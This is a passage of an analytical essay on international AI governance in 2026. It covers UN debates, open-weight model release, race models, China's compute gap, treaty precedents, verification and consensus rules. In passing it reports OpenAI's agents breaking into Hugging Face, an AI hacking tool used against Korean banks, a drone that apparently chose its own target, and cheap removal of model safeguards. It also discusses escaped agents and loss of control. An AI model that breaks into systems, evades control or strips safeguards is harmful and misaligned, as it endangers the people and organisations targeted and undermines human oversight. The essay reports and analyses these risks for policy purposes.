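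Britain is also asking other governments for safeguards that it has not yet put into a dedicated law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Ministers have a practical case for this order, since the leading American laboratories could respond to strict British rules by releasing their models elsewhere first, and common standards would make that harder. But a British law would give other governments a working example, and Britain could pass one without their agreement. If the Manchester talks fail, the government will have spent a year waiting when it could have legislated alone.

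### Whether developers should release powerful models openly

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Strictly, a model is open source only if its developer releases more than that, including the code, but diplomats often use the term for both kinds. Fu encouraged governments to support open source and openness as a contribution to global technological progress. His wording does not oblige Chinese companies to keep publishing their models, or China to let them.

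Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued for openness at the September session by describing an attack on his platform by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Such restrictions can hinder defenders because investigating an attack requires asking detailed questions about malicious code, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may not be able to distinguish a defender from an attacker.

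According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Delangue said the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers have better tools than defenders, or a few companies and countries have better tools than everyone else. He argued that open models would spread both capability and control.

But the attacker can download the same model. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall them, monitor what people do with them or repair a dangerous flaw in every copy. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can at least suspend an account. Delangue's example shows that a less restricted model can help a defender, but one successful defence cannot show which side gains more overall. That probably depends on how capable the model is. Defenders have much to gain from an older model,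 and attackers learn little new from it because its dangers are fairly well known. The case for open release is weaker for a frontier model that can do something no earlier system could, because its developer may discover the danger only after release.

The United States and China both have an interest in promoting open models. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them, partly so that the world would build on American ones, and China's cheaper models have been winning users abroad. Much of the diplomatic argument is therefore about whose open models other countries will use. Britain's wish to keep AI away from bad actors is harder to reconcile with unrestricted release, because a developer cannot vet people who download a public file. An agreement would need to define which capabilities make a model too dangerous to publish. Open-weight models also make it harder for a rule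 to work if only some countries adopt it.

### How to weigh access against restraint

Many governments' immediate worry is that they will not have enough access to AI. Fu told the Council that AI is the common wealth of humanity and must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He said every country has the right to choose its AI technology, products and services according to its needs and the market. He condemned exclusive "small circles" and pressure on countries to take sides, which he said hurt smaller states' development and split the world into incompatible technical systems.

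He named no country in the reported remarks, but the complaint fits American policy closely. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has urged partners to do the same. It regards the chips as both military and commercial goods, while China calls the restrictions an attempt to hold back its development. Both descriptions can be true, since the same chips can train commercial and military models.

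Critics could call Fu's principle inconsistent with China's own practice. China requires companies to register AI services with the state before offering them to the public, and leading American chatbots are not officially available there. A Chinese official could answer that the principle concerns each country's right to choose, which includes the right to exclude foreign products. But by the same reasoning the United States could choose not to sell chips, unless one country's right to choose a product obliges others to supply it, and China has not explained why it would.

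"Access" also covers several things. A ministry may want a cheap model that works in the national language, a university may need trained staff, and a government with larger ambitions may want its own chips and data centres. China has made training and capacity-building central to its diplomacy and works on them through a group of friendly states at the UN, which Ambassador Fu Cong addressed in May (Fu 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). The United States offers its partners American technology. Both arrangements widen access but leave the recipient dependent on a supplier.

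President Emmanuel Macron of France wants to avoid this dependence. He told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power, language models and AI industry. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it, and promised a global AI hub that would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities.

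Macron's proposal shows how widening access to AI can conflict with restraining its development. More regional developers would make power less concentrated, but more laboratories could cause an accident and more governments would have to agree to any global limit. Macron acknowledged that a race to build frontier models was under way and said France intended to take part. France may sincerely want rules, but its rivals will ask whether the rules it proposes would slow them down more than French companies.

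Britain disputes that governments have to choose between regulating AI and benefiting from it. Miliband told the Council that people would get the full benefits of AI only once it was regulated, and the ministerial answer of 27 November describes action on critical risks as a way to "drive adoption". Kratsios treats new global structures as an obstacle to those benefits. People have taken up AI very quickly without global rules, so regulation is not a precondition for use. But a serious accident could turn governments and the public against AI, and a country that had put it into hospitals and power grids would have the most to lose.

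### Who should check developers

Because the governments disagree about institutions, they also disagree about who should examine the companies. The United States relies on existing domestic law and the companies' own safeguards, while China relies on state regulation. China has binding rules on algorithms and training data, and requires companies to label AI-generated content clearly. However, its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities first issued in 2024, only recommends measures, even in version 3.0. These recommendations can guide regulators and companies, and may later become legal requirements, but they do not prove that a laboratory has followed them.

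The common weakness of these national systems is a conflict of interest. The US and Chinese governments both want their own developers to lead, so each has a reason to regulate them leniently, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does. Supporters of national control can argue that only a state can compel a company to hand over records, and that foreign inspectors might take commercial or military secrets. This is a serious problem for any international inspectorate, but it does not rule out narrower checks, such as sharing the results of agreed tests without handing over the model.

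Britain wants independent experts to examine how developers manage risk, and Burnham has offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute. This could help governments that have no testing body of their own. But he is only asking companies to be transparent and offering to evaluate their models, so they could decline both. Chinese officials may also hesitate to accept the institute as a neutral examiner because it belongs to a single government, one with close American ties. On the day Burnham went to New York to call for closer cooperation on AI, Britain announced a new defence partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems.

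Macron wants countries to be able to audit the models they use without depending on "a handful of private actors". Open-weight models make this easier because an auditor can run them without the developer's permission. Auditing a closed model requires the developer's cooperation or legal force. Altman and Amodei asked for ways to report incidents across borders, and Delangue proposed mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Traces would be more useful than a company's summary, but a developer would have to remove passwords, personal data and details that could help someone repeat the attack.

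Outside checking meets the most resistance in military AI. Fu said countries should develop and use it with caution, avoid miscalculation and an arms race, and ensure humans always make the final decision. He opposed using it for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians. In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The two statements are compatible because China expects armies to have AI weapons and is asking for humans to control them.

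The objection is that an officer who has five seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine formally makes the "final decision" but may have no chance to question the machine's choice. China also declined to endorse the last two summit texts on military AI, and the United States declined the more recent one. A government may support human control while disagreeing with other parts of a text. Even so, the principle of human control gives other armies no way to check whether anyone is following it.

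Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor at the University of Michigan, told the reporters Borenstein and Peltz that a Russian drone in the war in Ukraine had chosen its own target in August and killed three Ukrainians. They wrote only that the drone was "seemingly" using AI. A month after the strike, Russia told the Security Council that human control came first and that each state should decide how to ensure it.

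## Whether AI rules can work without the main rivals

Even with this much disagreement, willing governments could still write AI rules together. According to the argument from participation, such rules would fail because the risky work would continue in any leading country that stayed out.

The argument's first two premises are well supported. A cyberattack or an escaped AI agent can cross a border in seconds, and most AI capability is in two countries. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022, 72% of the computing power for AI has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

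But even if no state can contain the risk alone, one state's rules can still do some good, for example by preventing accidents in its own laboratories, whatever happens elsewhere. The third premise, that a rule fails if it leaves out any of the main rivals, therefore needs its own argument.

### Total effort, the weakest link and the single best effort

Scott Barrett, an American economist, studies global public goods, which benefit every country, including those that contribute nothing. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he distinguishes three ways in which countries' contributions can combine:

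- **Total effort.** The result depends on the sum of what everyone does. A tonne of greenhouse gas does the same harm wherever it comes from, so any country's cut helps.
- **Weakest link.** The result depends on whoever does least. Smallpox would have survived if one country had failed to eliminate it.
- **Single best effort.** One success is enough for everyone. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines that the whole world now uses.

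A missing rival reduces the result of a project that depends on total effort, ruins one that depends on the weakest link, and makes little difference to one that depends on the single best effort. For the last kind, *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) gives the example of deflecting an asteroid, which one capable country could do for the whole planet.

Progress in shared safety research depends mostly on the single best effort. If an American laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its operators, Chinese developers can use it without a treaty. But they have to choose to use it, and the laboratory may keep the method secret if it also helps to build stronger models.

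Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, especially with open-weight models. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in this class, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. A model that could guide an amateur through making such a pathogen would be dangerous whichever country it came from.

Cyberattacks already work this way to some extent. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. Public reports said the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea could not have prevented this by regulating its own AI developers. But banks can fix their software, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, so the risk does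 not depend only on the least careful developer.

Reducing the risk of loss of control is a total-effort problem, in which every laboratory's precautions help, even though one uncontrolled system could harm everyone. Any laboratory could have an accident, and when each one's chance is small, the combined risk is close to the sum of those chances. It becomes a weakest-link problem, in which precautions elsewhere make little difference, only if one developer is so reckless that a disaster is almost certain.

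These categories describe what restraint achieves, but not why a government would accept it. Barrett's book of the same title has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", meaning agreements on what states ought not to do. Every country may gain if all hold back, but each would gain even more by carrying on while the others hold back. A ban on training dangerous AI systems has this problem whether or not one country's restraint would reduce the risk.

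### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Two rivals, A and B, each have a 4% chance of causing an AI disaster in any year, and all other states together have a 1% chance. A safety rule would cut these figures to 1% for each rival and 0.25% for the other states combined.

If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 minus the chance that everybody avoids one. Without a rule, that is 1 − (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.99), or 8.8%.

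| Who follows the rule | Risk from A | Risk from B | Risk from others | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4% | 4% | 1% | 8.8% |
| Everyone | 1% | 1% | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| Everyone except B | 1% | 4% | 0.25% | 5.2% |
| Everyone except A and B | 4% | 4% | 0.25% | 8.1% |
| Everyone except B, which speeds up | 1% | 7% | 0.25% | 8.2% |

A rule without B would still be well worth having, though it would achieve only about half of what a universal rule would. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 60% with no rule, 41% if only B stayed out and 20% if everyone joined.

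If both rivals stay out, the rule achieves only about a tenth of the possible reduction. This result is the strongest support for the argument from participation, but it does not cover the case where only China stays out.

The result changes if B responds to A's restraint by taking more risks. If B's risk rises to 7%, the increase cancels most of the rule's benefit. At about 7.6%, the world would be no safer than with no rule. On these numbers, a rule without B "fails" only if the others' restraint causes B's risk to almost double, an effect called displacement.

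Real risks might not be independent. If A and B use the same methods, the same flaw could cause a disaster in either country, so restraining only A would achieve less. Restraint would also achieve less if B were extremely reckless. If B's yearly risk were 90%, restraint by everyone else would lower the total yearly risk only from 90.5% to 90.1%.

### Why a race could cause displacement

A well-known model gives a reason to expect B to react. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its main assumptions. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The safety level is the team's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins,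 and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

The original model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, have full enmity, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could overtake it with any level below 0.5. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the follower cannot overtake it even with no precautions. The leader then wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity were half as strong, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.6.

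Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, better knowledge of who is ahead can each increase the danger.

The same model can test a law that requires full safety from the leader only. With a lead of 0.3, the follower would win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to about 30%. But with a lead of 0.6, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 without the law. The law would let the follower win with a level just under 0.4, raising the chance of disaster from 40% to about 60%.

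A one-sided rule can thus make the world safer when the race is close, but more dangerous when the leader is far ahead and already fairly careful. The leader loses the race in both cases, which explains why a leading country would resist such a rule. That resistance does not prove that the rule would achieve nothing.

The model leaves out a lot. In it, only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had not won the race. Safety work in the model always slows a team down, although in practice customers also pay for reliable products. The modeled race happens only once, so the teams cannot build trust or punish cheating.

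Other models give different results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which competitors keep racing for fear of coming second, however large the shared catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Models like these show that displacement is possible, but estimating its size requires evidence about the actual rivals.

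### How much China could speed up

If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones could take over the riskiest work only if they had enough computing power, and they have much less than the American ones. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

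This comparison covers only two sites, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese centres may match or slightly exceed the one in Horinger. But the shortage is national. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Construction will not close the gap soon either, as Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site by early 2028.

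China also gets computing power from smuggled chips and from chips its companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put the rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These routes depend partly on American policy, and the technology commentator Michael Parekh wrote in late November that Washington and the American laboratories had moved that month to close them.

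China's models are much closer to America's than its computing power would suggest. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. Others still see a gap, and its size depends on what they measure:

- In June 2026, Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in overall performance, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) attributes these figures to Bloomberg Intelligence.
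- In July, British and American government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.
- The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, put China 3 to 12 months behind, according to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu in September.
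- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could reach nine months.

The average gap between two countries' AI models can differ from the gap in the skill that matters most. In September, an American developer reported that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that only five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release, and concluded that nobody could still assume China was safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

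The change from six months to five is small. The more important change is that, according to the committee, anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American rule that delayed a dangerous capability at home would therefore have given the world about five extra months in this case. That is enough time to repair many software flaws, but not enough to treat the danger as contained.

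The committee also investigated why American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models. It found that the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used the Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

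This is good evidence that customers will switch, so if a safety rule made American models more expensive or less useful, some of their users would probably move to Chinese ones. But it is weaker evidence for the displacement the argument needs. The companies switched for price and flexibility, not because of a strict safety rule, and a cheap model that answers customers' questions is not a new frontier system. The committee's chairmen also want the United States to build its own alternatives. Their press release, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

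Serving more customers could compete with frontier research for scarce chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that it intends to run models for users on them and has no plans to use them to train new models. More customers would bring in money for research later, but Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms currently earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

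American restraint might even slow China down. The House committee says much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract them by distillation, training a model on another model's answers. If the committee is right, slower American progress would leave Chinese laboratories with less to copy. In the invented example, if B's risk fell from 4% to 3% because A held back, the total would be 4.2% instead of 5.2%.

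The evidence supports some displacement, mostly of users and existing capabilities, but does not show that Chinese laboratories could quickly take over the most demanding work. A laboratory short of chips could still become more dangerous by skipping tests, because risk does not depend only on computing power.

### Three treaties that began without major powers

Governments have often made rules without some of the countries that mattered most. The results do not show that such rules generally fail, but none of these cases is very similar to AI.

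#### The landmine ban

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has more than 160 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, although they rose again with later wars. The treaty also influenced countries that had not joined. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War and paid for much of the world's mine clearance.

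The landmine ban was weakest among members that felt threatened by a country outside it. Russia laid mines across large parts of Ukraine after its invasion in 2022, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began leaving the treaty because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia was using. An AI rule that a main rival has not joined could lose members for the same reason.

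The mine ban treaty's successes are harder to repeat with AI. Keeping mines out of the ground in Mozambique saves lives there whatever Russia does, whereas a model published in one country can help an attacker anywhere. Most armies could also manage without anti-personnel mines, but governments see frontier AI as central to their economic and military future.

#### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

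China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 22 years after it took effect, but the treaty survived. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but today there are nine. The treaty is only part of the reason, because security guarantees from the United States and the Soviet Union also helped.

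China's absence from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still did harm. American officials concluded that China had helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme while China was outside the treaty, and Pakistan is now one of the nine nuclear-armed states. But the treaty gained members without China, and China later joined, which would have been impossible if the other members had waited for China before starting.

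The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent for AI than it first appears. The main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated it together and were members from the beginning. It also let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and mainly restrained everyone else, whereas a rule on frontier AI would have to restrain the leading AI powers.

#### The Montreal Protocol

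The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of how a partial agreement can grow, because its members made it expensive for other countries to stay out.

Barrett explains that if some countries cut production, factories elsewhere can sell more, so pollution moves instead of stopping. He calls this trade leakage, the same idea as displacement. The protocol's members therefore restricted trade with non-members in the chemicals and in products containing them. The agreement would take effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. After that, an outsider stood to lose more in trade than it could gain by continuing to pollute.

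Money helped too. In 1990 the members agreed to compensate developing countries for the extra cost of complying, and China joined the following year.

An American estimate from 1988 shows why participation in the Montreal Protocol mattered. The world would have lost 50% of its ozone by 2100 without any controls, 49% if only the United States had followed the protocol, and 1.2% if the protocol worked as planned. Acting alone would still have brought the United States benefits worth 65 times its costs, largely by delaying the damage. A rule can therefore be well worth adopting alone even if doing so doesn't solve the problem.

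The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases is an example of an agreement without such incentives. The United States declined to ratify it, and other countries went ahead anyway. Barrett argues that the protocol gave key countries no good reason to join and could not reduce emissions much without the United States.

Customs officers cannot stop people from downloading an AI model the way they can stop a container of refrigerators, but they can stop chips, and governments can restrict access to cloud computing or to their markets. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The Council uses this estimate to argue against selling the chips, but by the same estimate, the United States could offer China a lot in return for limits that others can check.

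Such an offer would be risky, because nobody could take the chips back if China broke its promise. Access to chips in foreign data centres would be easier to withdraw. Only the United States could make most of this offer, so an AI version of the Montreal Protocol would need at least one of the main rivals as a member from the start. It would also need enough other members, since *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

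### What others can check

A rival's signature is not enough either, because compliance also has to be verified. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. In the invented example, if country B signs the rule and ignores it, the yearly risk is 5.2%, the same as if B had stayed out. The outcome may even be worse, because the other countries believe they are safe.

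Outsiders can already find large data centres and estimate their size. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images of Horinger to estimate how much electricity the computers could draw. Blurred colours on some of the fans showed they were turning, which suggested the buildings were in use. Cottier and Bye then combined this evidence with estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out how many chips were inside.

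Their result has a wide margin of error, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is precise enough to show that China has no data center as large as Colossus 2 at that site, but not to enforce an exact limit. Smuggled chips are even harder to count, and Epoch AI's estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Satellite images also cannot show whether a site's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or whether anyone tested the model for safety.

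Checking the training itself would require access to the chips or their records. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the snapshots. This could reveal a forbidden run without continuous supervision. But inspectors would need to know where the relevant chips were, and developers would need protection against theft of their models. The United States and China are not known to have tried anything like this together.

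Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are easier to examine. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. But such a test comes too late to stop a dangerous release. The House committee adds that Chinese models can have security weaknesses that ordinary tests may miss, a problem that is not unique to Chinese models.

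Unreleased models and new training methods are the hardest to check. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a limit based on chips would have to become stricter over time.

Governments once had a similar problem with oil tankers, which flushed oily water out of their tanks at sea. Limits on how much oil tankers could release failed because nobody could monitor the releases. In the 1970s, governments instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port inspectors could see these tanks, and ports could turn away ships without them. Barrett describes compliance with the new rule as perfect.

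An AI agreement could likewise start with what inspectors can see, such as where large data centres are and how many chips they hold. These are only indirect signs of danger, because a registered data centre can still train an unsafe model, whereas a tanker with separate tanks releases less oil by design. Registration would mainly help rivals know where to look and make a very large training run harder to hide.

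### The United States as the missing rival

The argument also applies to the United States, which is at least as much of a holdout as China. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls on AI at the September session.

American participation may also matter more than China's. If risk roughly follows computing power, American laboratories create more of it. Suppose A's yearly risk is 6% and B's is 2%, the rule would cut each to 1%, and the other states' figures stay as before. The total without a rule is again 8.8%. With the rule, the total would be 3.2% if B were left out and 7.2% if A were left out. The known incidents of summer 2026 also involved American agents, though the record may be incomplete.

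The American reply is that restraint would let China catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines this argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Supporters of a race want to slow their country's competitors and avoid rules that would slow their own country. They assume, among other things, that someone else is already racing or soon will be. The paper argues that racing is a poor strategy even for a government that cares only about its national interest.

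The reply is a convincing argument against a long American pause with no Chinese commitment. If China is 3 to 12 months behind and keeps developing AI, it could catch up within a year. Americans who expect China to misuse that position have a serious reason to refuse a pause, even if it would reduce the risk of accidents.

The argument is much less convincing against rules that cause little delay. Reporting an escaped agent within three days would not give China the lead, and a few weeks of outside testing before release would use up only part of the American lead. China's shortage of chips gives the United States more time for such measures, as does any dependence of Chinese laboratories on American models. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a lead reduces the danger only because it lets the leader be more careful. An American government that never accepts any delay gives up that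 benefit.

China has its own reason to refuse a worldwide freeze on computing power. A freeze at today's levels would leave the United States with about seven times as much as China, based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share. Chinese officials could fairly say this would make the American lead permanent. The United States would be unlikely to agree to a limit that let China catch up. A joint limit would therefore have to offer China something for staying behind, such as access to chips, and give American officials a way to see how China used what it received.

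## How consensus decisions work, and the long talks on autonomous weapons

Even if the United States and China joined the same talks, the participants would still need a way to reach decisions. Many international bodies decide by consensus, and critics who find them slow blame this rule. They usually cite the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. In November 2026, governments there again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

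### Consensus, unanimity, majority vote and veto

| Rule | What a decision needs | Effect of abstaining or staying silent | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every participant votes yes | Blocks the decision | Anyone |
| Consensus | Nobody formally objects | Lets the decision through | Anyone |
| Majority vote | More than half of the votes, or a larger share such as two-thirds | Usually counts for neither side | Nobody |
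| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Makes nine votes harder to reach, but is not a veto | Any of the five permanent members |

Under consensus, a text is adopted if no government objects when the chair asks, whereas unanimity requires every government to vote for it. A government that dislikes a text but does not want to be blamed for blocking it can therefore let it pass and then read out its reservations.

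Security Council resolutions follow neither rule, since one could pass even if six elected members voted against it. The complaint that everyone has to agree applies instead to the Council's agreed statements, which need the consent of all 15 members, including the ten without a veto. It also applies to the G20 and to the convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons.

The General Assembly also adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, but any member can request one. Because the others can outvote a lone objector, it has less bargaining power there than in a body that never votes, where it can block a decision for as long as it likes.

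### How consensus weakens a text

A consensus negotiation usually starts with a draft from the chair, who leaves out anything that seems certain to draw an objection. Delegations propose changes, and disputed words go into square brackets. The chair then looks for wording that allows the brackets to be removed. Finally, the chair asks for objections and, if there are none, adopts the text with a strike of the gavel.

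A government that could accept the draft may still threaten to object, hoping for a concession. The threat is most convincing from a government that would be content with no agreement. Governments that want an agreement have more to lose if the talks fail, so they usually concede first.

Negotiators can remove an objection by choosing words that each side can read differently. In 2023 the parties to the weapons convention asked their experts to formulate elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate reprinted in United Nations, 2025). Supporters of a treaty could read "instrument" as a treaty, and opponents could read it as guidelines. Negotiators can also delete the disputed passage. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Belgium warned the experts in 2026 against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs.

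One government can hold the result far below what the others want. Suppose 0 means no agreement, 10 means a strict ban, and one state's ideal text is a 1. That state will accept a 2 at most, because a 2 is as far from its ideal as no agreement. Even if the other 127 parties want an 8, they cannot get more than a 2 by consensus. They could offer the state something else in return for a 3, such as help with its own defence, but a powerful state may not need anything they have.

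### Why governments keep the rule

The main defence of consensus is that no court or police force can make a major power obey a weapons treaty. A state is more likely to comply with a rule it helped write and accepted, partly because its officials will have checked the text with the army and the lawyers first. Consensus also prevents a majority from imposing restrictions that would affect only other states. Under majority voting, a hundred states with no autonomous weapons could ban them without giving anything up.

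High compliance can be misleading, though. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most of their treaties partly because those treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. By this reasoning, high compliance with a consensus text may only mean that objectors removed all the difficult requirements.

The defence of consensus is a good reason to seek the agreement of the states whose conduct matters most, which for frontier AI are the United States and China, but a much weaker reason to let any one of 128 or 193 governments block the others.

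### The chance that somebody blocks

If each of *n* parties independently has the same chance *p* of blocking a text, the text passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, it passes 86% of the time with 15 parties, 28% with 128 and 14% with 193. A large group can therefore fail often even when no party is especially hostile, because more parties have a chance to object.

If two large rivals each have a 40% chance of blocking a text, it passes 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) when they negotiate alone. With 126 other parties, each with a 1% chance of blocking, it passes 10% of the time. Removing the other parties helps, but it can't raise the chance above 36%. If the two rivals became more willing to agree and each blocked only 10% of the time, the text would pass 81% of the time between the two of them and 23% of the time with the other 126 present.

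Real governments do not decide independently. Allies coordinate, and a state that dislikes a text can stay silent if it knows another will object. A text between the two rivals would pass 60% of the time if they always blocked on the same occasions, but only 20% of the time if they never did.

Drafters can also weaken a text in response to objections. If this lowered each party's chance of blocking from 1% to 0.1%, the text would pass 88% of the time with 128 parties. A large consensus body may therefore adopt something nearly every time, but with less and less in it.

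### The talks from 2014 to 2026

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or that cannot be aimed at soldiers without also hitting civilians. Its parties add a separate agreement, called a protocol, for each kind of weapon. The United States, Russia, China and India are all parties to the convention.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and two more in the following years. In December 2016 they created a group of governmental experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and most of its speakers are diplomats.

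In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. These confirm that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. They also state that people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The principles do not define an autonomous weapon, ban anything or provide for any checks.

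At the December 2021 review conference, the parties agreed only to keep talking, although campaigners had hoped for more, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from the United States and Russia and reported that campaigners were considering a separate process outside the convention. In March 2022, Russia objected to the agenda of the experts' next session, so delegates had to meet informally.

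The 2023 mandate gave the experts until 2026 to finish their elements. Under the resulting draft, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others. By July 2026, the draft contained a definition of the weapons and several prohibitions. In a working paper for the last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states not to weaken the definition, which it called essential to everything that followed (ICRC, 2026).

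The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, called this an important step. But *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the report as heavily watered down. Magnus Løvold works for a fund that campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but he followed the talks closely.

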